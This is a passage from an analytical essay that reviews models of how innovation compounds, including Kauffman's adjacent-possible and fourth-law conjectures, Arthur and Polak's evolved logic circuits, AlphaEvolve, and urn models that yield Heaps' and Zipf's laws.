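where a sets the overall speed and the square brackets stand for combinations, up to a size set by n. The factor (1 − x) shrinks to zero as the capacity fills up. The result is a long slow start, a sudden rise and then a level line at full capacity. Ordinary logistic growth is fastest at half capacity, and Andrecut gives the same figure for this equation. In fact the peak comes later, because combinations keep multiplying after the halfway point. With n at 10 and α at 0.3, one of Andrecut's own settings, it comes at about 76 per cent, so growth is still speeding up when three quarters of the capacity has gone.

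A second version of the model limits growth with a resource that production uses up and that regrows at its own rate. At a regrowth rate of 0.2, the number of items in Andrecut's simulation rises rapidly and stays high. At 0.1, items and resources rise and fall in turn, like predators and prey. At 0.075, production collapses after a brief rise.

Andrecut also lets items and resources spread across a grid of 256 by 256 cells. Waves of new items travel outwards from a small square in the middle, consuming resources. Because the grid wraps around at its edges, the waves eventually collide and break up into irregular patches. The simulation shows how an innovation might spread, but it cannot show whether distance prevents a blow-up, because the ceiling already prevents one. Distance alone seems unlikely to do so, since a region cut off from all others is still a small TAP system and will explode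 by itself, though later, if its items can combine.

### When each pair gets only one chance

In the TAP equation, a combination that fails keeps the same chance of succeeding at every later step. *The Interacting Branching Process as a Simple Model of Innovation* (Sood, Mathieu and colleagues, 2010) describes an earlier model without these repeated chances. Inventions arrive in generations, and the model pairs each member of the newest generation with every invention in use, including itself. Each pairing yields p new inventions on average, and the model never pairs two old inventions again.

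A generation that produces no inventions ends the process for good, even if no invention has been lost. With N inventions in use, each new one has p · N successors on average, and growth becomes self-sustaining once this number exceeds 1. If p is 0.01, that takes more than a hundred inventions. A process that starts with one invention reaches that point only if every generation along the way happens to produce at least one more, and most of these generations contain a single invention.

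Sood and colleagues find that, for small p, the chance of survival is about e^(−0.89/p). The processes that survive pass through a bottleneck of about 0.67/p generations, or 67 when p = 0.01. They then grow faster than exponentially, with the number of digits in the invention count roughly doubling each generation. Earlier models that tracked only averages had a sharp threshold below which invention always died out, but when chance is included, some processes survive at any positive p. This correction means little in practice for a process that starts with a single invention, since its chance of survival at p = 0.01 is about 1 in 10^39.

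Obsolescence makes the bottleneck harder to pass, but not impassable. If old inventions disappear at a rate of up to about 2.6p per generation, surviving processes still grow steadily towards the explosion. At higher rates, they get stuck at a low level, and only a rare burst of new inventions can get them past it.

### A fixed chance for every combination

Most of the explosive versions assume that a combination's chance of success does not depend on how many other combinations there are. Hordijk, Steel and Kauffman (2022) make this assumption for molecules in *Autocatalytic Sets Arising in a Combinatorial Model of Chemical Evolution*, where every possible combination of existing species has a small probability of reacting at each time step, and that probability depends only on the size of the combination. In the model of Sood and colleagues, a pair gets its chance only while one of its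 members is new, but other pairs still do not reduce that chance. The first form of ageing is an exception, because a combination's chance falls as newer inventions follow its parts. Growth from pairs is still explosive there if γ is below one half, because the average chance of a pair falls more slowly than 1/M while the number of pairs grows as M². Andrecut's ceiling and exponential ageing reduce the chances of combinations far more sharply as the stock grows, and neither version explodes.

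The growth rate c · M² assumes that each pair of items has the same chance of being tried in a given year, however large the number of items, M, becomes. Molecules in a flask meet on their own, but people have to try out combinations of tools. A thousand items form about a hundred times as many pairs as a hundred items do, so people would have to run about a hundred times as many trials a year to keep the chance per pair constant. If the number of trials grew only in proportion to M, that chance would fall as 1/M, the growth rate would become proportional to M, and growth would be exponential.

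## Do biospheres and economies expand as fast as they sustainably can?

The combinatorial models take the success rate of combinations as given. Kauffman has suggested that living systems set their own pace of exploration and settle near the fastest pace they can survive. He proposed this in *Investigations* as a candidate fourth law of thermodynamics. He suspects that economies behave the same way.

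### The conjecture

In *The Nonergodic Universe*, the seventh chapter of the book, Kauffman conjectures that every biosphere expands the "dimensionality of its adjacent possible, on average, as rapidly as it can", and does so without destroying itself.

Kauffman means the law only for systems that built themselves. In the chapter that KurzweilAI reprinted, he argues that no law could cover every system that takes in energy from outside. A computer is such a system, and for most programs the only way to learn the output is to run them. But unlike a computer, the biosphere had no designer, so it might still obey a general law.

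Kauffman takes his definition of dimensionality from physics. The position and momentum of every particle on and around the Earth form one point in a space with six dimensions per particle. He divides this space into tiny cells and counts the neighbouring cells that the system could enter next from some point in its present cell. He argues that a litre of living bacteria could enter far more neighbouring cells than a litre of the same bacteria ground up, because small chemical changes switch genes on and off in living bacteria. Nobody could carry out this count for a drop of water, let alone a planet, and the result depends on how finely one divides the space.

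Kauffman later put the idea more simply. In *What's Your Law?* (2004), he says the biosphere advances into the adjacent possible "at the maximum rate it can sustain", but admits he is very unsure about this. In Edge's *What Do You Believe Is True Even Though You Cannot Prove It?* (2005), he hopes for a law that biospheres expand as fast as possible while roughly maintaining the diversity they already have.

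### Why exploring too fast would be fatal

Kauffman's main argument for a speed limit is a thought experiment he calls Noah's Vessel. Somebody puts two of every species into a blender and breaks open all their cells. The mixture would contain perhaps 100 trillion kinds of protein. If each has a one-in-a-trillion chance of catalysing any given reaction, each possible reaction would have about a hundred proteins that catalyse it. New molecules would react to form more new molecules without end. Kauffman calls such a mixture supracritical.

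A single cell, by contrast, is subcritical by Kauffman's preferred estimate. Suppose a new molecule enters a cell with 1,000 kinds of small molecule and 100,000 kinds of protein. It can react with each of the small molecules, which makes 100 million pairings of a reaction with a protein. Kauffman's preferred guess for the chance that a given protein catalyzes a given reaction is one in a billion, so the new molecule sets off 0.1 new reactions on average. Because this number is below 1, the chain of reactions soon stops. A supracritical cell would keep producing new molecules until some of them poisoned it.

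Communities of microbes lie in between. If a community becomes diverse enough to turn supracritical, the new molecules kill some of its species and diversity falls. Immigration and mutation then raise it again. Kauffman therefore expects communities to stay near the boundary, but his figures don't establish where it is. If species shared no molecules and mixed freely, a community would need four species to cross it at a catalysis chance of one in a billion, and about a hundred at one in a trillion.

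His second argument comes from the chemists Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster. Mutation lets a population explore new genotypes, but too much of it destroys good genes faster than natural selection can preserve them. In the simplest version, the best genotype survives only if σ · Q > 1, where σ is its reproduction rate relative to the rest and Q is the share of its copies without errors. A genotype that reproduces twice as fast as its rivals must therefore copy itself perfectly more than half the time. Eigen and Schuster called the breakdown beyond this threshold the error catastrophe.

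In economies, Kauffman argues, firms introduce new products for profit. If products became obsolete before firms could earn back their cost, innovating firms would go bankrupt and innovation would slow. This limits how fast firms can sustainably innovate, but it does not show that they innovate at close to that pace. Economists have long argued that they innovate more slowly, because inventors capture only part of the value of their inventions and so invest too little in research.

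### What a test would have to measure

Testing the conjecture would require measuring how many kinds of things exist, how fast new kinds arrive, and how fast they could arrive before the system began to break down. This maximum rate has to be estimated independently of the observed rate so that the two can be compared.

The answer also depends on what "fastest sustainable" means. Suppose, for illustration, that introducing e new kinds per century destroys e²/100 old ones. At e = 50, the system loses 25 kinds and its diversity grows by 25, the maximum possible. At e = 100, it loses as many kinds as it gains. If the law is about the growth of diversity, the system should be at e = 50. If it is about the fastest exploration that keeps existing diversity intact, as in the 2005 version, the system should be at e = 100, where diversity doesn't grow.

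Kauffman's formulations support both answers. He proposes that the workspace expands as fast as it can, yet in *Candidate Laws for the Coconstruction of a Biosphere*, the next chapter of *Investigations*, he places communities at the boundary where new molecules begin to kill species. Under another candidate law in that chapter, the net arrival of species slows to a halt as a community approaches its maximum diversity.

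In the same chapter, Kauffman proposes an experiment in which researchers would expose increasingly diverse communities of microbes to new small molecules and measure how many further kinds of molecule appear. He and a colleague once planned a version with mosses but did not carry it out. He concedes that he does not know whether communities are near the boundary, or what form the law would take. He reports no measurements from such an experiment in his statements of 2004, 2005 and 2022 either.

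The error threshold comes closest to an independently known limit, and the evidence about it is mixed. Kauffman reports that viruses mutate at rates just below it, as his conjecture would suggest, while bacteria stay far below it for unknown reasons. Yet in an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988, several of twelve *E. coli* populations evolved mutation rates about a hundred times higher than normal and survived for thousands of generations. Kauffman suggests that faster mutation might make whole communities supracritical, a danger that would not appear in a flask containing one species. This would reconcile the bacterial evidence with his conjecture, but it is untested.

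Kauffman also cites a calculation by the biophysicist Harold Morowitz. Some chemical bonds let a molecule grow longer, and others end the chain. At equilibrium, the share of bonds that extend chains is highest at an energy per unit of volume close to the average for the Earth's biosphere. Kauffman's caution about this result is justified, because the calculation concerns which conditions favour varied molecules and gives no rate at which new ones appear.

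### The fourth law of 2022

Kauffman (2022), in *Is There a Fourth Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work*, proposes a weaker law under the same name. Under this version, the number of possible things, the number of actual things and R, the ratio of possible to actual, can all increase, and tend to do so in an evolving biosphere. The law no longer includes the claim that they increase at the maximum sustainable rate.

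To calculate R, Kauffman runs the TAP equation twice, first with a success rate of 1 for the possible and then with a lower rate for the actual. This almost guarantees that R rises, whatever real biospheres do, because at a success rate of 1 the count explodes within a few steps, while at a low rate it is still on its plateau. The first run also counts everything reachable in several steps, which is far more than the adjacent possible.

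Kauffman's evidence from nature is a single ratio, which cannot establish a trend. It comes from a variant of his protein example, in which life may have tried 10^60 proteins, an estimate he takes from Eigen, out of some 10^2600 possible chains of 2,000 amino acids. He also writes that R and its reciprocal, 1/R, can both increase, which is impossible. He seems to mean that the actual occupies an ever smaller share of the possible, in which case 1/R falls.

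From this shrinking share he concludes that entropy, a measure of disorder in physics, has decreased and that the second law of thermodynamics is not universal. But the share of possible proteins that life has tried is not thermodynamic entropy, and the second law forbids a decrease in entropy only in an isolated system. As Cortês and colleagues note in *Biocosmology*, life on Earth runs on low-entropy sunlight and sends higher-entropy radiation back into space, so order can grow here without violating the law. They also warn that "entropy" has no settled meaning for living systems.

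### The uses of a screwdriver

Kauffman doubts that anyone could list the adjacent possible in advance. His favourite example, in *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013), is the uses of a screwdriver. It can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door, but its further uses have no definite number and no order in which one could work through them. He concludes that no algorithm can list them all or, in general, find a new one.

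Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, apply the argument to evolution. Some fish have a swim bladder, a sac of air that keeps them from sinking or rising. In their account, it evolved from the lungs of earlier fish after water got into them. A worm or bacterium could then evolve to live in the bladder. Nobody could have named these possibilities beforehand or known that a list of them was complete. Physicists predict motion by first stating every condition a system could be in. Longo and colleagues argue that biologists cannot do this, and that therefore no law "entails" the course of evolution, meaning that nobody could deduce it from a law and a starting point.

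Physicists can handle systems in which the number of particles changes. Longo and colleagues reply that a new electron has known properties, whereas a swim bladder adds a property that did not matter before. *Physics and Five Problems in the Philosophy of Mind* (2009) makes a similar point about probability. We can calculate the odds for 10,000 coin tosses because we know all 2^10,000 possible outcomes, but nobody has such a list for evolution.

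In *The world is not a theorem*, Kauffman and Roli (2021) go further and claim that set theory does not apply to affordances, the opportunities that organisms can seize, and that there can therefore be no mathematical theory of them. The claim that AI cannot exploit the adjacent possible is based on the same reasoning.

Taken literally, the claim about lists is too strong. A computer could print every possible English text in order of length. The output would include a description of every use of a screwdriver that anyone will ever put into English, along with a great deal of nonsense. But nobody has a general method for picking out the descriptions that are true, so nobody can count the useful possibilities in advance. This conclusion is weaker than the original claim, and it leaves open how well people can predict the next products in practice. Swedish product records offer some evidence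 on that question.

### Can there be a top speed in an unknown space?

Kauffman has held both views from the start. In the chapter of *Investigations* that announces a candidate fourth law, he also doubts that anyone can state the possible configurations of a biosphere in advance. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition in the Evolving Universe?* (2024) combines the mathematical theory of the adjacent possible with the claim that no law entails the evolution of life. Kauffman repeats that claim in *Emergence Is Not Engineering*, an April 2026 interview in Noema, where his example is that no one can deduce that an engine block can crack coconuts from knowing that it can serve as a paperweight.

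The two views are compatible if the law concerns only totals. The gas laws predict the pressure in a bottle but not where any molecule will go, and a law of expansion might likewise predict how fast novelties appear but not which ones. Kauffman and Roli, in *Beyond the Newtonian Paradigm*, propose a "statistical mechanics of emergence", though they give up on deducing how the biosphere evolves. This is difficult because ordinary statistical mechanics calculates averages over a known set of states.

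Some rates of novelty can be measured without a list of what is possible. Biologists can count the new species that appear in the fossil record. They can also estimate the chance that the next specimen will belong to an unseen species from the share of specimens that are the only ones of their species so far. This estimate assumes that future samples resemble past ones, so it could fail when something like a swim bladder opens a new niche.

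A maximum rate doesn't require a list of possibilities either. Engineers find the breaking load of a beam by adding weight until it breaks, and biologists could similarly raise the mutation rate or chemical diversity of a community until it collapses. The limit is even easier to find for molecules, since chemists can state in advance which chains of a given length are possible. A maximum rate therefore makes sense for molecules and species, but much less for "the diversity of what can happen next", which Kauffman wanted the law to describe, because that includes uses nobody has thought of.

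The philosopher R. van der Merwe raises a different problem in *Stuart Kauffman's Metaphysics of the Adjacent Possible*. Presumably not everything imaginable belongs in the adjacent possible, so something must determine what does. Kauffman believes that the fourth law emerges along with the biosphere, and van der Merwe argues that such a law cannot determine what was possible before it emerged. This is a serious objection to Kauffman's metaphysics, but a measured limit on how fast biospheres or economies can sustainably expand would not depend on whether the objection succeeds.

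### Extinctions, standstills and the missing selection

Mass extinctions are hard to reconcile with a biosphere that always expands at a safe speed. They are especially hard for Kauffman to explain, because he thinks ecosystems cause many extinctions, large and small, through their own dynamics. He therefore claims only a long-term trend, which is reasonable, but he never says over what period. Unless that period is fixed, a defender can dismiss any collapse as a temporary departure from the average.

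Long standstills pose the opposite problem. People made stone hand axes to much the same design for more than a million years. The plateau in the TAP equation could explain this well, but its length depends on the success rate. The conjecture requires that rate to have been as high as early humans could sustain, and no archaeological evidence shows that a slightly more inventive band would have destroyed itself.

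It is also unclear what would push a biosphere towards its maximum. Natural selection works on competing organisms, but the Earth has only one biosphere. A cell may do better at a safe distance from the boundary, and Kauffman describes staying subcritical as the best defence.

His best reply is a simulation in which selfish changes improve a whole ecosystem. Each species has genes whose effects depend on one another, and it can change the strength of that dependence. The program accepts a change only if it immediately benefits the species that makes it, and successful species can invade the niches of others. The dependence settles at an intermediate strength, and extinctions become rarer. Selection between individuals can therefore tune a property of the whole system. Although species come to survive longer in this model, the results do not show that new kinds appear at the highest possible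 rate.

The word "sustainable" can also make the conjecture true by definition, because any biosphere that collapses can be said to have expanded too fast, and one that barely changes for a billion years to have expanded as fast as it could. Kauffman's proposed experiment would avoid this circularity if researchers first located a community's breaking point and then checked whether undisturbed communities live close to it. Nobody has proposed a comparable test for an economy, where the breaking point would be much harder to find without damaging the economy itself.

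## What happens when technologies are evolved from simple parts on a computer?

A computer can run a small artificial world of technologies many times to show how they build on one another, but nobody can rerun a real economy. Arthur and Polak (2004) did this with logic circuits in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*. Arthur is the Santa Fe economist from the first section, and Wolfgang Polak was his colleague at a FujiXerox laboratory in Palo Alto. Their program builds combinations and checks whether they do anything useful, whereas the TAP equation assumes that some share of combinations works.

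### How a circuit becomes a part

A logic circuit turns a set of ones and zeros into another set of ones and zeros. Its truth table lists the output for every possible input, so the table describes what the circuit does, however it is wired. Each run starts with a single component, the NAND gate, which has two inputs and outputs 0 only if both are 1. Engineers can build every other logic circuit from NAND gates.

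Arthur and Polak gave the program a list of needs, each the truth table of a useful function. The list includes negation, AND and OR with up to 15 inputs, tests of whether two numbers are equal, and adders for numbers of up to eight binary digits (bits). There are 87 needs if each size counts separately.

Each step of the simulation works as follows:

1. The program draws between 2 and 12 components at random. Half of the draws come from a favoured set, which contains the NAND gate and every circuit that exactly meets a need. Nearly all the others come from the circuits that the program has kept so far.
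2. It wires the components together at random, without loops. When it joins two circuits, each input of the second has a 20 per cent chance of staying open as an input of the whole. Otherwise the program connects it to a random output of the first.
3. It compares the new truth table with the needs. It keeps the circuit if it comes closer to some need than any existing circuit does, or if it does the same job as an existing circuit at a lower cost. The cost depends on the number of components.
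4. A circuit that the program keeps replaces the one it beats, including inside other circuits, and becomes a single component for later steps.

The step ends when the program finds a useful circuit or has tried a set number of combinations, so one step can include many trials.

The program also keeps circuits that are only partly right. For example, TECH-712 added two 2-bit numbers but got the lowest digit wrong. The program later produced a working 2-bit adder by attaching parts that corrected this digit.

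### Which circuits the runs reached

Within 250,000 steps, the basic design produced AND and OR circuits with eight inputs, a test of whether two 4-bit numbers are equal, a test of whether one 3-bit number is less than another, and a 4-bit adder. It also produced an eight-input exclusive-OR, which outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. No single run produced all of these circuits.

The speed at which complicated circuits evolved depended heavily on the list of needs. When Arthur and Polak cut the list to 13 needs that they considered useful for building adders, an 8-bit adder appeared within 64,000 steps. With a more general list, some runs took over 675,000 steps to reach even a 4-bit adder. A long list produces a varied library of circuits but is slow to produce any specific complicated circuit.

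They then removed the full adder from the short list. This circuit adds three bits, so it can add one column of a sum and the carry from the previous column. Without it, not even a 2-bit adder appeared in a million steps. When the full adder was on the list, the 2-bit adder sometimes appeared first, because partial solutions to one were useful for the other.

In *An Experiment in Evolution*, an excerpt from his 2009 book, Arthur writes that several runs of about a quarter of a million steps, or 20 hours of machine time, reached an 8-bit adder. The original paper reports that circuit only for the streamlined design. A later experiment suggests that 64,000 steps was fast even for a short list of needs. For *Investigation Into Open-Ended Fitness Landscape Through Evolutionary Logical Circuits*, Suyama and Sato (2020) modified the original program and gave it 16 needs, including all eight adders.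 None of their 20 runs with a single searcher met every need within 100,000 trials, although some may have found the 8-bit adder and missed another need.

### The odds against blind search

The truth table of a circuit with n inputs and m outputs has 2^n rows, with 2^m possible entries for each row. The number of possible functions is therefore (2^m)^(2^n), which grows extremely fast.

| Circuit | Inputs | Outputs | Possible functions |
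|---|---|---|---|
| Full adder | 3 | 2 | 65,536 |
| 2-bit adder | 4 | 3 | about 3 × 10^14 |
| 4-bit adder | 8 | 5 | about 2 × 10^385 |
| 8-bit adder | 16 | 9 | over 10^177,554 |

Arthur and Polak correctly conclude that random combination alone would have a negligible chance of finding an 8-bit adder in 250,000 steps. But the last figure in the table overstates how unlikely success is, because random wiring does not produce all functions equally often. Most of those functions need far more gates than an adder. In the Construction Physics essay *Information and Technological Evolution*, Brian Potter puts an 8-bit adder at 68 NAND gates. There are fewer than 10^260 ways to wire 68 gates to 16 inputs and pick nine outputs, and at least one of them is an adder. Blind search among circuits of that size would therefore succeed at least once in 10^260 attempts on average, which is still a negligible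 chance.

Stepping stones replace this search with a series of short ones. Suppose the program already has a 3-bit adder and a full adder. Joining them produces a 4-bit adder if one of the full adder's three inputs receives the carry from the 3-bit adder and the other two stay open. The 3-bit adder has four outputs, so under the wiring rule the chance of this is 3 × (0.8 × 1/4) × 0.2², or 2.4 per cent. The program must also draw the two circuits in the right order, which has a chance of about 1 in 1,600 if the favoured set contains 20 circuits. Roughly one join in 67,000 therefore produces a 4-bit adder.

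If the favoured set contains 60 circuits, only about one join in 600,000 succeeds, because there are nine times as many pairs to choose from. A larger library offers more combinations, but each one comes up less often. This is probably part of why the general list was so slow.

Adders suit this method because a large adder repeats the pattern of a small one. Arthur and Polak also tried random truth tables, which have no such pattern. When the goals were complicated random tables, the program often could not reach them from the usual stepping stones. The program also did worse when random tables were the stepping stones.

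*Accidentally Demonstrating the Limits of Evolution* (2026), published on the pro-intelligent-design website Science and Culture Today, makes a similar point as a criticism. It objects that the circuits are either simple or repetitive, and that the experimenters had to reward the stepping stones. Both observations are largely correct, and the second raises a fair question about why useful stepping stones should exist in the real world. But the article also counts the absence of comparators, multiplexers and decoders as a failure. The program did evolve comparators, which test whether two numbers are equal or which is smaller. Multiplexers and decoders were not on the list of needs, so the program had no basis for keeping one even if it built it.

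### Bursts of invention and avalanches of obsolescence

Arthur describes new circuits arriving in bursts, which he calls miniature "Cambrian explosions", after long gaps in which little happened. A full adder might appear after 32,000 steps, and adders for two, three and four bits would follow fairly quickly. Likewise, once an OR circuit appeared, versions with three, four and five inputs came soon after.

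The order of discovery also varied. In some runs, the program found implication (a function that is false only when its first input is true and its second is false) before negation, a simpler function. It then used implication in dozens of other circuits, and simpler components replaced it only later.

Suyama and Sato found the same bursts in all their runs with a single searcher. The number of inventions rose quickly, levelled off and rose again. They suggest that once a run has used a key circuit, such as an OR gate, in all the ways that meet a need, progress stops until another key circuit appears. They noticed this pattern only after the runs and say that it needs further testing. If it holds, the number of inventions grows in repeated steps rather than levelling off once before a takeoff.

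Old circuits disappeared in bursts as well. If circuit A is used only as a part of circuit B, and the program finds a better way to do B's job, A drops out, and so may the parts that only A used. Arthur and Polak identify these avalanches with Schumpeter's "gales of destruction", in which new products ruin old industries.

Across 20 runs, small avalanches were common and large ones rare, roughly following a power law, in which frequency falls as a fixed power of size. Power laws also appear in physicists' models of sandpiles, where adding a grain may move almost nothing or set off a landslide. Systems that reach this state on their own are said to show self-organised criticality. Arthur and Polak call their evidence "suggestive" in one place and a "strong indication" in another. The weaker word fits better because their avalanches never exceeded about a hundred circuits, and many other distributions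 look like power laws over such a short range.

### Digital organisms

Arthur and Polak compare their stepping stones with an experiment on artificial evolution. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues evolved computer programs that copied themselves with random errors and competed for processing time. The ancestor could copy itself but not perform any logic functions. Programs earned extra processing time for performing any of nine logic functions, and more for harder ones. The hardest was EQU, which compares two inputs bit by bit and marks where they agree. The only logic instruction available was NAND.

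EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50 populations, the experimenters rewarded only EQU, and it never evolved. This matches Arthur and Polak's finding that complicated functions need rewards for simpler ones along the way.

Lenski and colleagues found that no single intermediate function was necessary for EQU, while Arthur and Polak's program never found a 2-bit adder without the full adder on its list. Some mutations that harmed a digital organism when they first appeared later became steps towards a complex function. Arthur and Polak's program cannot take such a route because it discards any circuit that is not an immediate improvement.

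Random variation is also more realistic for organisms than for inventions. Potter (2026) points out in *Biological Evolution and Information Acquisition* that evolution does generate its variants by chance, while the randomness in a simulation of technology only measures how hard a working design is to find.

### Why the number of circuits does not explode

The TAP equation gives every combination a chance in every step, but Arthur and Polak's program tries only a limited number per step, however large its library, and ends the step at the first success. The number of circuits can therefore rise by only about one per step, so it can't grow faster than linearly in the long run.

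Actual growth was far slower. Over a million steps, the total number of circuits invented stayed below about 1,000. The number in use, which corresponds more closely to the item count in the TAP equation, was even smaller and sometimes fell when a new circuit made several old ones obsolete.

The fixed list of needs would eventually end growth, because the program keeps a circuit only if it serves some need better or more efficiently than the existing circuits do, which can happen only a finite number of times for each need. Suyama and Sato stopped each run once it had met all 16 needs.

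Their experiment also shows how much the number of trials matters. They let groups of one, two, four or eight searchers work separately and share their circuits after each trial.

| Searchers | Runs that met all 16 needs within 100,000 trials |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 20 |
| 2 | 2 of 20 |
| 4 | 11 of 19 |
| 8 | 20 of 20 |

Groups of eight took between 37,000 and 77,000 trials. The number of inventions still grew proportionally less than the number of searchers. Suyama and Sato suggest that a larger group gains little at first because everyone has to wait for the same few basic circuits.

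Real inventors cannot test every combination either. *Technology as a Search Problem* (Potter, 2026) cites a rough calculation by the economist Matt Clancy. Wikipedia listed 272 named equations describing regularities in nature. If a technology can use any subset of them, there are 2^272 possible subsets, more than some estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. The pace of invention therefore depends on how many combinations inventors test and how well they choose them.

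The experiment shows that invention by combination need not lead to an explosion, but it is a poor test of the TAP equation because its design ruled an explosion out. A fair test would need to let the number of trials grow with the library and let new technologies create new needs. Arthur and Polak say that they would ideally have let needs arise from agents living in the artificial world, but chose a fixed list to avoid the complication.

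### What the experimenters supplied by hand

The experimenters' most important contribution was the list of needs, which defined success and provided the stepping stones. For the shortest lists, they used their knowledge of how to build an adder to pick needs they thought would help. The program also received an exact score for every circuit, including how close a failed one had come, whereas an inventor whose prototype doesn't fly learns much less from each attempt.

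Arthur and Polak also chose the drawing probabilities, the cost rule and the limit of 12 components, but they report that their results were not very sensitive to such settings. Potter's attempt to rebuild the simulation partly supports them. According to Construction Physics, his version took a million steps to reach an AND circuit with 15 inputs, an equality test for 6-bit numbers, a circuit that applies exclusive-OR to seven pairs of inputs, and a full adder. When Potter made the program discard every circuit that did not meet a need exactly, it met about as many needs as before. He concedes that differences between the two programs could explain this. The largest adder he lists is the full adder, so partial solutions such as TECH-712 may still matter for larger adders.

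Construction Physics' *The Invention Algorithm* argues from case histories that real inventors nearly always start with a concept, a basic idea of which components and effects would do the job, rather than by combining parts at random. The physicist Charles Townes worked out the concept of the maser, a forerunner of the laser that amplifies microwaves, on the back of an envelope on a park bench. A good concept rules out most combinations before anyone builds them, so the number of steps in the experiment is a poor guide to how long real inventions take.

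### Programs that build on their own discoveries

More recent systems replace random wiring with a language model that proposes changes to computer code. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues presented in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). It stores programs and their scores in a database, shows some of the better ones to the language model, and tests the changes the model suggests. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in about 20 per cent.

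Reusing earlier discoveries helped, since the results were worse when the researchers made the language model start from the same initial program every time. But AlphaEvolve mostly builds on earlier attempts at the same problem, whereas Arthur and Polak's program could use a circuit found for one need as a part for any other. AlphaEvolve also needs people to supply an automatic test for each problem, much as Arthur and Polak supplied truth tables. Its discoveries have made Google's computing, including the training of language models, somewhat more efficient. Novikov and colleagues call these gains moderate and say they take months to feed back into a better version of the system.

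The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues described in 2025, goes further and rewrites its own code. It keeps an archive of coding agents, which produce modified versions of themselves. Over 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. Progress levelled off early when a single, unchanging agent made all the modifications. The system also made less progress when each version could build only on the latest one, because a bad change was then hard to undo. Both the archive and the self-modification therefore contributed to continued progress over those rounds. The score cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it is no test of whether such progress would ever become explosive.

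## How do urn models describe one novelty opening the way to others?

Urn models represent history as a series of random draws. The best known of them adds further possibilities to the urn whenever something is drawn for the first time. The models do not represent how people combine parts or whether the result works.

The mathematician George Pólya published the basic urn model in 1930. An urn holds balls of various colours. Somebody draws a ball at random and puts it back with ρ extra balls of the same colour. A colour drawn early therefore becomes more likely to be drawn again.

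Pólya's urn eventually runs out of new colours. If it starts with 1,000 balls of different colours and gains one copy of the drawn ball after each draw, the expected number of distinct colours drawn after n draws is about 1,000 · n / (1,000 + n). This is about 500 after 1,000 draws and 900 after 9,000, and the number can never exceed 1,000.

In 1984, the mathematician Fred Hoppe removed this limit by adding a special black ball that brings in a new colour each time someone draws it. The black ball keeps the same weight as the urn fills, so new colours become rare. If it weighs as much as ten ordinary balls, a million draws produce only about 115 colours. Loreto and colleagues point out that one new colour in Hoppe's urn does not help another appear.

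### Five draws from an urn with triggering

Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2014), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, changed Pólya's urn so that one novelty makes others possible. Each step has three parts:

1. Draw a ball at random and write down its colour.
2. Put it back with ρ extra balls of the same colour.
3. If the colour has never come up before, also add ν + 1 balls (ν is the Greek letter nu), each of a brand-new colour.

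The urn represents what is possible, and the list of draws represents what has happened. A colour can stand for a word, a song or an invention. Tria and colleagues call something a novelty if it is new to one person and an innovation if it is new to everyone. They suggest that both follow the same pattern.

Suppose ρ is 2, ν is 1, and the urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Five draws might go as follows.

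| Draw | Chance of a new colour | Colour drawn | New colours added | Balls afterwards | Undrawn colours afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 in 2 | red | green, yellow | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 in 6 | red | none | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 in 8 | green | violet, orange | 12 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 in 12 | red | none | 14 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 in 14 | violet | brown, white | 18 | 5 |

Violet could not have been drawn in the first three draws, because it entered the urn only after somebody drew green. The number of undrawn colours rises from two to five, but the chance of drawing a new colour falls from certainty to 5 in 18. This is because copies of colours already drawn accumulate faster than new colours do.

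### Three regimes of growth

Let D be the number of distinct colours after t draws, and N₀ the number of balls at the start. Each first draw uses up one undrawn colour and adds ν + 1, so the urn contains N₀ + νD undrawn colours among N₀ + (ν + 1)D + ρt balls. The chance that the next draw is new gives the speed of growth:

dD/dt = (N₀ + νD) / (N₀ + (ν + 1)D + ρt).

After many draws N₀ no longer matters, and the result depends on whether triggering (ν) or reinforcement (ρ) is stronger.

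- If ν is smaller than ρ, draws far outnumber colours and the denominator is close to ρt. Then dD/dt ≈ (ν/ρ) · D/t, which gives D ∝ t^(ν/ρ). Growth is slower than linear.
- If ν is larger than ρ, a constant share of draws is new. Putting D = ct into the equation gives c = (ν − ρ)/(ν + 1). With ν = 8 and ρ = 4, four draws in nine are new.
- If ν equals ρ, that share is zero, so growth falls just short of linear. Writing z for D/t turns the equation into t · dz/dt ≈ −((ν + 1)/ν) · z². Hence 1/z grows as ((ν + 1)/ν) · ln t, and D ≈ (ν/(ν + 1)) · t/ln t.

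The slower-than-linear case is Heaps' law, which linguists first noticed in texts, where the number of distinct words grows as a power of the total number of words. In the urn, the exponent β equals ν/ρ. In the five-draw example β is one half, so in the long run a hundred times as many draws yield ten times as many colours. The formula does not require ν and ρ to stay fixed. In the preprint of the same paper, Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013) picked both at random at every step and got the exponent predicted by the averages of ν and ρ.

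### From Heaps' law to Zipf's law

The linguist George Zipf ranked words by how often they occur and found that the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. In the general form of Zipf's law, frequency is inversely proportional to the rank raised to a power α.

The urn produces this law too. When ν is smaller than ρ, a colour that first comes up at step s has come up about t/s times by step t. According to Heaps' law, the R-th new colour arrives at a step proportional to R^(ρ/ν). Its frequency therefore falls as R^(−ρ/ν), so α = ρ/ν = 1/β.

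This also means the earliest colours tend to stay the most common. Real popularity is less stable. *Waves of novelties in the expansion into the adjacent possible* (Monechi, Ruiz-Serrano and colleagues, 2017) found that new Twitter hashtags, computer code, words and songs rise and fall in waves alongside lasting favourites.

### Books, songs, tags and Wikipedia

Tria and colleagues tested the urn model on four large records of human activity. The books came from Project Gutenberg, the songs from the music site Last.fm, and the tags from Delicious, a site where people labelled their bookmarks. The table's last column gives the increase in distinct items that each exponent implies when the record doubles in length.

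| Record | Size | Exponent β | Increase per doubling |
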